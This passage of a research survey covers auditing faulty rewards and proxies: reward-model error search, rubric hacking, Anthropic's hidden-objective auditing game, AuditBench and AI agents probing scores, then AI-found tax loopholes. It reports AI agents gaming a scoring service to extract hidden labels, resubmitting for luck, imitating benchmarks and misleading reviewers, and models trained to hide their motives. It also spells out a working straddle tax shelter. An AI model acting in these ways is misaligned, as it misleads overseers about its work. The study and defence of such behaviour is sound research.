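The experimenters simulated all of these comparisons from the true reward, with some random error, instead of asking people to make them. This assumes that the judge knows the goal and can see everything relevant to it. A doctor comparing two records of an insulin simulation, each 5,760 steps long, might miss a brief but dangerous period of low blood sugar.

The insulin task also gives some support to the regress objection. Performance on it eventually deteriorated when training on the repaired reward continued for longer than it had during the repairs. In the traffic and lockdown tasks, longer training on the repaired rewards gave the same or better results.

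### Finding a reward model's errors

A reward model's own scores can guide a search for its mistakes, even though it has no written formula to correct. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start with a language model trained to give answers that people prefer. They build an answer by repeatedly choosing, from the language model's most likely next words, one that the reward model scores low. This should produce a good answer that gets a low score.

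To find the opposite error, they train another language model on reversed preferences, so that it gives bad answers, and steer it towards answers the reward model scores highly. An answer counts as a failure if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other answer in the original pair. They add the failures, both false passes and false rejections, to the training data with the correct rankings and train a new reward model.

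The experimenters made these variants for 5% of the original pairs, which added about 10% to the training data. The new reward models performed better on average when the experimenters padded, repeated or misspelled parts of the test answers, but slightly worse when they capitalised harmful words. On 512 ordinary pairs from each of two datasets, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% and from 68.8% to 67.0%. These drops are only three and nine pairs, so they could be chance. The starting accuracy may matter more, since the reward models already ranked about a third of ordinary pairs differently from people, and the repair did not change that.

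The method also assumes that the first language model's answers are good and the second's are bad. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini to measure how often this was true, but used the generated answers in training without having a person check them. They suggest collecting human judgements in practice. Of the three jobs of an audit, their method does detection and repair but not diagnosis, because it finds examples of errors without explaining them.

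### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward. The best-known system that does this is Eureka, which NVIDIA researchers and others introduced in 2023. A language model reads a simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions as computer programs. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy performs best, and gives the language model training statistics so it can write improved versions. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

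Eureka tries many candidate rewards because even those from the same model can vary widely in quality. In one run in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model wrote eight rewards for training a robot to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Later systems mostly change how the search works. For example, *R^2E* (2026) gives different roles to the models that propose rewards.

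Eureka chooses among rewards using a performance score that people supply. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can't define good performance itself. It can fix a reward that leads to low scores, but it will keep one that exploits a flaw in the score.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that in a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark's reward was at fault, since hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

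A developer without a simulator or a score could ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found this unreliable in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They had Gemini 3 write a reward from a description of what an insulin controller should achieve, then measured how closely its ranking of 500 simulated histories matched the true reward's ranking. On their scale, 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

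In another, less direct method, Gemini 3 first proposed a few measurable features, such as time spent at a dangerous glucose level. It then chose between imagined outcomes that differed in at most two features, and an algorithm worked out the features' weights from those choices.

| True goal and description | Model writes the reward | Model compares outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Health first, realistic description | 0.27 | 0.85 |
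| Health first, very detailed description | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Low cost and few deaths, realistic description | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Low cost and few deaths, very detailed description | 0.84 | 0.95 |

For the health-first goal, the same model with the same description gave much better results when it compared outcomes than when it wrote the reward directly. More detail hardly helped it write the reward, even though another model had produced the very detailed description from the true reward's code. The model seems to struggle with turning a goal into numerical weights rather than with understanding the goal. An auditor that recognises a bad outcome may therefore write a poor formula for avoiding it. However, each figure averages only three runs, and writing the reward directly worked better in one traffic task.

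### Rubrics that models attack and revise

For essays, advice and other open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request. A judging model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the fraction met. Language models can write rubrics cheaply, but an omitted or vague criterion leaves a loophole. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does this but places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

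The method resembles the search-and-repair loops for test suites. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious defect, and a judging model confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The loop keeps the revision if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. It runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

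Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with known preferences. Rubrics that a model wrote in one go ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Writing out answers without trying to exploit the rubric gave 72.8%, and trying to exploit it without writing out answers gave 71.7%, so both parts seem necessary. Training on the revised rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

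Unlike the loops for test suites, RubricArmor does not require known good answers to keep passing, so a revision could make the rubric too strict. If the revision in the Paris example requires the answer to say that the city is in Europe, a correct one-word answer loses marks. A criterion that only forbids false statements about the city's location would avoid this. The pairs with known preferences would reveal some of these errors, but the loop doesn't use them to accept or reject revisions.

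Fixed rubrics can also become outdated as the model changes during training, according to work cited in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with a loophole from those that fail to cover a new kind of hacking, and recommends updating rubrics as hacking appears. *AMARIS* (2026) has a model revise one set of criteria during training while another set stays fixed. It tells the model to avoid drastic changes when learning is going well. The fixed set limits how much a mistaken revision can change the reward, but any errors in the fixed criteria remain.

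### Where the correction comes from

These methods take their evidence about the goal from different sources.

| Method | Source of the correction | How the source can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Online environment repair | Reference solution and earlier passing attempts | Valid solutions may look different, and undetected hacks may look valid |
| Learned correction to a written reward | Preferences, simulated in the experiments | People may miss important details in long records |
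| Retrained reward model | Answers presumed good or bad because of the model that wrote them | The presumption may be wrong |
| Eureka | A performance score that people supply | The score may have its own loopholes |
| Comparing imagined outcomes | A model's reading of a written description | The description may omit what matters |
| RubricArmor | Judgements by language models | The judge may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the rubric |

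A reference solution is the most precise of these sources, but repairs may work almost as well without one. In one run, Lu and colleagues withheld the reference solutions, so each repair had to wait until an apparently honest attempt passed. The model solved 55 of the 120 held-out tasks, compared with 56 when repairs used the reference solutions. However, the model could already solve some of the training tasks. On harder tasks, there might be no honest passes to learn from.

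*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* similarly compared two versions of a reward-writing system that differed only in how they ranked candidates. One used the benchmark's own reward, and the other used a vision model's rating of the recorded behaviour. The two versions came first and second among the methods compared, which suggests that a model's judgement can replace a supplied score with only a modest loss in performance. But the comparison used benchmark scores, so it can't show which version came closer to what people wanted.

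The two human raters judged whether a robot had completed its task. Their judgements correlated well with the benchmark for simple manipulation (0.78), but poorly for assisting patients (0.36) and humanoid movement (0.26). Some of what matters in those tasks, such as the force on a patient's arm, is hard to see on video. Only when the researchers watched the recordings themselves did they discover that the vision model had also rated some in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

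## Tests of the auditors themselves

To measure how often an auditor errs, experimenters need cases where they know the right answer. They usually create these cases by planting a fault, then check whether the auditor finds it.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest in which auditors had to infer from a trained model's behaviour which proxy errors it was exploiting. One team invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models favour them, so the team concluded that the model was pursuing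 high reward-model scores in general. At first the model readily admitted this motive, so the team also trained it to hide it.

Four other teams investigated the model without knowing what the first team had done. After exploring freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that could examine a representative sample of the training data all found the cause and identified the 52 errors. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

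The successful teams all found the small set of documents that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors there or ask the model what it knew about reward models. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The researcher prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that might behave badly and looked through the features that became active.

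Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked as well. The autoencoder was more useful for tracing the cause of a particular symptom. When the auditor started from an omelette recipe with chocolate in it, text search returned only other recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors, and the researchers showed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate by switching them on and off.

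The contest is weak evidence about real audits. Only four teams took part, and a model with a real fault is unlikely to come with documents that explain it. The errors were also fictional, so the winners learned what the model believed about its reward model. To repair a real proxy, an auditor would still have to check whether the reward model made those errors.

### AI agents as investigators

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh many times, so researchers can measure its success rate. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to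 42%.

If the runs were independent, five of them would include at least one correct answer about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Pooling many runs succeeded only 42% of the time, so either the agents were making the same mistakes or the process didn't always select a correct answer when there was one. The 42% may also be too high for new cases, because the researchers had used this game while developing the agent.

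*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

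| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
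| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri is an open-source tool in which an AI agent holds simulated conversations with a model to bring out bad behaviour. With Petri's summaries, the investigator succeeded less often overall than with chat alone, but it identified a habit of deferring to users more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17. It identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. The two approaches tend to miss different behaviours, so they are worth combining.

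The 58% average combines very different success rates. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. For the average to be 58%, its success rate on the other half must have been about 31%. A developer who tested auditors only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how often they succeed.

Sheshadri and colleagues also had a proxy problem. Because full investigations are expensive, they developed their tools by checking whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the hidden behaviour. But some tools that produced good clues did not help the investigator, because it used the tools too little, failed to separate the clues from irrelevant output, or did not draw the right conclusion from them.

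The outcome of the 2025 game depended on training data, and later work addresses this reliance. Natural language autoencoders translate a model's internal activity into readable sentences. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, agents using them outperformed baselines on an automated auditing benchmark and could succeed without the training data. Another approach, introspection adapters, trains a model to report behaviours it learned in earlier training.

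Audits for reward hacking have also become more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Its score for how hard its audits are to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' rate of hacking did not change significantly. This is some evidence that earlier audits did not miss much hacking because they seemed artificial, although the improved audits could still usually be told apart from real use.

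### Testing for false alarms

AuditBench measures misses much better than false alarms. Every model in it has something to find, and the investigator is not penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An agent that always suspects flattery would therefore get credit for every flattering model, and the benchmark would not measure how often it would wrongly suspect sound models.

Two of the agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* show this trade-off more clearly. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other searches for anything concerning, with no specified target. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but in doing so it produced many possibly concerning transcripts that a person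 had to review. Catching more faults means more work for reviewers, who sometimes dismiss correct warnings, as they did at Anthropic.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a blind test in which a human auditor working with an AI agent examined five models and had to predict which were saboteurs. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, and two were benign. Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits can catch a saboteur that does not try to hide. Two benign models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Detection can also fail because a model conceals its conduct, which is a separate problem from the quality of the proxy.

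### Training against graders with known errors

An auditor that performs well in a test may do worse once a model is being trained to satisfy it. To study this, an experimenter needs to know the true reward of every attempt, not just of a sample. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where all these rewards can be known.

A small program decides whether to allow or block an action, based on ten attributes such as the requested tool and the user's role. The model must explain the decision by naming the attributes responsible for it. There are only 124,416 combinations of attributes, so a computer can check them all and list every minimal reason, meaning a set of attributes that settles the decision and from which nothing can be removed. The true reward is

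F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

minus deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. P is the share of the cited attributes that belong to some minimal reason, and R is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers.

The team then trained a model of 4 billion parameters against several faulty graders while recording the true reward. For example, the sufficiency grader asks only whether the cited attributes are enough to settle the decision. Suppose the only minimal reason consists of three attributes:

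| Attributes cited | True reward | Sufficiency grader |
|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 1.00 | Full marks |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | Less than full marks |
| Eight, including all three | 0.55 | Full marks |

The grader ranks the padded explanation above the incomplete one, but the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader makes such mistakes, a rate they call the selection error. They wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often the grader ranked the worse of two higher, with a tie counting as half a mistake.

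The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Grader | Selection error | Grader's score at the end of training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall (R) only | 0.132 | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Decision only, ignoring reasons | 0.504 | 1.00 | 0.714 |
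| Misreads 5% of attributes at random | 0.043 | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 30% of attributes at random | 0.308 | 0.46 | 0.641 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 (on training tasks) | 1.00 | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency grader, the model learned to pad its explanations with extra attributes, citing 8.6 on average by the end of one run, up from 5.1. The explanations did not get longer, so an auditor watching for long answers would have missed the padding. The grader that checked only the decision failed because almost every attempt stated the right decision. In 137 of 150 steps, all attempts at a task got the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from.

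The sufficiency grader and the grader that randomly misread 30% of attributes left the model about equally bad. A developer would have noticed only the random misreading, because it lowered the reported score to 0.46, while the sufficiency grader gave near-perfect scores as the true reward fell. A grader that makes fewer ranking errors can therefore be more dangerous if its errors all favour the same trick.

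Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers who can't avoid bias should make graders too strict instead of too generous. They base this on a formula fitted to their results,

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact grader, s is the selection error on the training tasks, and u is the share of training steps in which attempts at the same task got different rewards. The fitted β was 1.81 for graders that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. But β measures harm per unit of error that reaches the model. The heavily misreading grader, which underrates explanations, did as much total harm as the sufficiency grader because its errors affected every step. The better argument for strict graders may be that their failures are easier to see.

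Before training, the language-model judge gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.884, when the true average was 0.731, so the team informally expected the model to hack it. However, the audit showed that the judge ranked explanations fairly accurately, and training against it produced a true reward as high as training against the exact grader did. The judge's task was easy, because it only had to identify which attributes an explanation cited, and the rest of the grading was exact calculation. The result also comes from a single run, so it is little evidence that a model can safely judge whether an argument is right.

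When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, the sufficiency grader did harm in all ten runs, clearly in seven. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the explanations the team tested accounted for the smaller loss. An audit before training may therefore show what kind of failure to expect but not how bad it will be.

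Even the exact reward could mislead on new tasks. On real access policies, the model that had learned to pad had the highest average F₁ of any version (0.779) because citing nearly everything happened to score well there, though its precision was tied for lowest.

### AI researchers that can see their own scores

An AI agent that proposes repairs and receives a score for each one is also optimising a proxy, namely the score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had such agents look for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The labels are a faulty proxy for the right answers, so a good method has to make the strong model more accurate than the labels it learns from. In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, as a reward model does.

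The score was the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a strong model that scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

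Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. They found several ways to exploit this and other features of the tests:

- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.
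- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- In coding, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong model's own knowledge.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched some, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Some methods that relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on tests with harder or different data, which are the usual check for overfitting.

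The agents could make unlimited submissions, so the 0.97 is best read as a score on data they had repeatedly optimised against. Other tests suggest part of the improvement was real. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks when the researchers transferred it without changing its design, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods in the production training system for Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough, so the method may still be useful at that scale.

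### Repairing ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents less opportunity to cheat. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. They submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract labels one at a time. A monitoring model read the code for every method before it ran and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

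For each failure, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark result was measured as the share of the gap to a perfect result that the agents closed, and their score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. This makes it hard to do well by exploiting one weak benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

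With several benchmarks, the improvement did carry over. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also did better in almost every comparison using Petri's simulated conversations. Petri is the most independent of the tests because the researchers did not use it to select these methods. The methods also kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

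Benchmark scores sometimes differed from the results of independent tests. In an extra experiment, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judging model rated as novel. These methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. But in Petri's conversations, the novel method for reducing flattery did worse than the ordinary one, while the one for reducing power-seeking did much better.

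The agents also outscored 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and call their evaluations "only proxies" for misalignment in real use. For instance, they rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but a method could damage some other ability unnoticed.

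Another test was closer to what a developer might do in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of it. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score in this test, so the score could not serve as an independent check. A fair comparison of the two versions of Opus 4.8 would need an audit that neither was trained against.

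After the main experiments, another monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent, in its reasoning, called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts did more than one). Cheating got a method into the top three only once, through resubmission.

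The remaining cheating was much milder than in April, which suggests that the tighter rules worked. But the model and the task had also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

Nobody planted any cheating for this monitor to find, so its miss rate is unknown. If it caught only half of the cheating, the true rate would be about 4.9%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. Opus 4.8 also both ran the agents and gave the monitor's final verdicts, so if it does not recognise a shortcut as cheating, it could use the shortcut and then approve it.

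### Fewer errors or less visible ones?

According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), alignment research includes many loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. AI agents doing this research could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that both people and other agents miss, and developers would wrongly conclude that their next model was safe. This could happen even if no agent meant to deceive anyone.

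Some evidence suggests that stronger auditors miss fewer faults. McAleese and colleagues found that larger critics overlooked fewer planted bugs, and Rajan's newer attacker beat far more graders than the older one did. Neither result shows whether the faults the stronger model missed were harder for someone else to spot.

The experiments in this section don't answer that question either. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the investigator's tools but kept the same investigator. Arunkumar and colleagues trained against a single language-model judge. Their comparison of the sufficiency grader with random misreading shows that the number of errors does not always predict how visible they are. But both graders were simple rules, so the comparison doesn't show what happens as a judging model improves.

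An experiment could separate how many errors an auditor makes from how many of them reviewers catch. It would give auditors of different strength the same proxies with planted faults, and have the same reviewers check every audit. Suppose a weaker auditor makes 20 errors and the reviewers catch 15, while a stronger one makes 10 and they catch 3. The stronger auditor makes half as many errors, but seven go unnoticed instead of five. The experimenters would have to count false alarms as well as missed faults, and plant kinds of faults that the reviewers had not been told to expect.

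## Auditing the objectives of institutions, platforms and laws

Tax codes, social media feeds and hospital targets also reward measurable behaviour, so taxpayers, platforms and managers can exploit them much as a model exploits a grader. The health-cost audit showed that people can find and correct a faulty proxy when they have a separate measure of the goal. Researchers have since tested whether AI can find faults in laws and rank social media posts by something other than engagement.

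### Searching for loopholes before a law passes

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, compares tax law to software in *Hacking the Tax Code*, on his site Schneier on Security. The tax code takes a year's financial information as input and outputs the tax owed. Some of its bugs are mistakes. A typo in a hastily drafted 2017 US law classified military death benefits as earned income, so bereaved families received unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Other bugs are loopholes, such as the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies such as Google and Apple used to avoid US taxes by exploiting how several countries' tax laws interact.

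In 2021, Schneier extended the argument to AI in the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*. He expected AI to overtake people at finding flaws in software, and saw no reason it couldn't learn to do the same with tax laws, financial regulations or election rules. A software company can use such a tool to secure its code before release, and legislators could likewise test a new tax law before passing it. Schneier claims only that the loopholes they found would become part of the debate, not that legislators would close them all.

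Schneier's main worry is the laws already in force. A software company can issue a patch quickly, but changing a tax law takes a political majority. When he wrote about the error over death benefits, Congress still hadn't corrected it, though everyone agreed it was a mistake. Tax authorities can sometimes act faster. At the end of 2017, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled out most attempts to escape a new limit on deductions by paying the next year's property tax early. But an AI that found hundreds of loopholes at once could overwhelm both legislators and tax authorities. Loopholes that nobody closes often become normal practice, and lobbying sometimes makes them legal later.

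Testing laws in advance helps only if the government searches about as hard as the people who would profit from a loophole. In the 2021 interview *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, Schneier predicted that accounting firms would use AI to find tax dodges to sell to their customers. He also called the idea of AI hackers "super speculative", though it is less so now that researchers have run experiments.

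### Tax shelters written by language models

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies, 29 of them from an IRS register. Public descriptions leave out the details needed to carry out a strategy, so a tax expert spent at least nine hours reconstructing and checking each one. The researchers then gave two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5, the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete strategy. An expert graded the answers from 0 to 3. The top grade required a strategy that worked legally, met the goal and made basic commercial sense, even if it differed from the known one. Each model wrote 36 strategies, and 11 of o1-preview's and 7 of Claude 3.5's received the top grade.

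One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a straddle, which is a pair of investments where one gains whatever the other loses, held in a fund that passes its gains and losses to its members. Suppose a taxpayer owns 80% of the fund and each side of the straddle moves by $100. The fund first sells the losing side, which gives the taxpayer a loss of $80. Other members then put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 40%. When the fund sells the winning side later in the same tax year, the taxpayer receives a gain of $40. The straddle broke even, but the taxpayer can report a net loss of $40. Selling both sides in the same year avoids the restrictions Congress placed on straddles.

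The expert judged that this strategy worked, and the researchers found no earlier description of it in court decisions, IRS documents or other sources. They can't rule out that o1-preview had seen a private description in training, but tax advisers guard such plans closely. o1-preview's task was also easier than a real audit, because US tax law runs to hundreds of thousands of pages and the researchers had already picked out the passages that made each known strategy possible.

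Although the models occasionally produced a good idea, they often accepted bad ones. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that it would certainly fail, then asked newer models whether the result was still "viable", meaning it had a reasonable legal basis. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20, while an expert would have accepted none. None of these models called a sabotaged strategy legally correct, but this is little evidence of their ability, because the researchers had rewritten the sabotaged steps until none of them did. The same models' grades for the newly written strategies also agreed poorly with the expert's, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48.

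In software, running the grader once can confirm an exploit. Confirming one in tax law takes legal research by specialists, many of whom charge over $1,000 an hour, and even they can only predict what a court would decide. Newer models would probably write better strategies and reject more bad ones, but a tax authority would still need experts to sort through the results.

### Translating the law into code

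A computer can check a tax plan if someone first translates the law into formal rules. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of corporate and tax laws this way. Their program generated many ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, with Bermuda available as a tax haven, and calculated the after-tax profit of each.

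The tax plans being compared all did the same business, so their profits should have been nearly equal in a tax system without loopholes, but profits fell in sharp steps from one group of plans to the next. Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. Those counts revealed the Dutch half of the Double Irish scheme but not the Irish half. A second program then searched the most profitable plans for a shared structure and found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that rents intellectual property to a Dutch company, which rents it to the rest of the group.

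The method therefore works on a loophole that the researchers already knew about and chose as their test case. Searching for unknown loopholes would require translating far more law, and Fratrič and colleagues found that even the larger language models they tried made too many mistakes. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes a similar approach to the US tax code, in which language models translate the law and a logic program checks it for contradictions. It concludes that the logic program is essential for reliable results. But if a language model mistranslates a rule, the program will check the mistranslated version.

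### Rediscovering loopholes that regulators have closed

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) tested loophole searches on a wider range of rules. The researchers took 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They also wrote 20 invented rule systems with planted loopholes, then rewrote them as rules from fictional worlds.

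A model reads the rules and how outcomes are scored, then writes a plan. A second model converts the plan into actions and calculates the score. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring plans more likely. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploits one, the system adds a rule against it and the search continues. The table shows the average share of known corrections for which each method found a matching loophole.

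| Search method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of plans, no training | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules added | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolving the plans by combining and varying them | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real rules. It nearly matched the best method on the planted loopholes but fell well short on the fictional versions. However, the best saved version of a model trained only on the real rules scored over 15 percentage points higher on both invented sets than models trained on those sets directly. For the real rules, a legislature could still get most of the benefit by asking an existing model for many plans. The real loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have memorized some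 of them, but memorization can't explain the results on the fictional versions.

The percentages for real rules may be too high for another reason. A judging model decided whether each plan matched an amendment, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may give too much credit to broad plans. In their airline example, one plan that counted towards nine of ten amendments reads like a list of travel tips, including comparing fuel surcharges, taking only hand luggage and booking a flight with a stopover at the real destination. A regulator would learn less from this than from nine separate explanations of what was wrong.

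The experiment also tested repairs. In five of the real rule systems, the search continued for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding loopholes even after its scores had peaked. Many of the added rules blocked the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, much as *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts. Multiplying penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful exploit but barely changed how many loopholes the model eventually found.

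Some repairs did resemble good law. For US rules on drug patents, the first added rule matched a 2003 reform, and later ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision and bills that Congress has not yet passed. Liu and colleagues suggest using such searches on new rules before they take effect, with experts checking every result. One practical obstacle is that the model often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. An honest official who explains the purpose of the search may therefore get less help than a firm that asks only for the highest return.

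### Scoring posts for something other than engagement

A social media platform chooses its own proxy, so it can replace it without waiting for a legislature. Thomas and Uminsky report a former YouTube engineer's criticism that the site's focus on hours watched rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who distrust all other media keep watching. Language models now make it possible for platforms to score millions of posts for complicated qualities such as their effect on public life, which platforms had few practical ways to do until recently.

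In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested such a score on X during the 2024 US election campaign. They used eight attitudes from earlier research on threats to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A language model checked each political post for all eight, and a post that expressed at least four counted as polarising. About a tenth of what participants normally saw met this standard.

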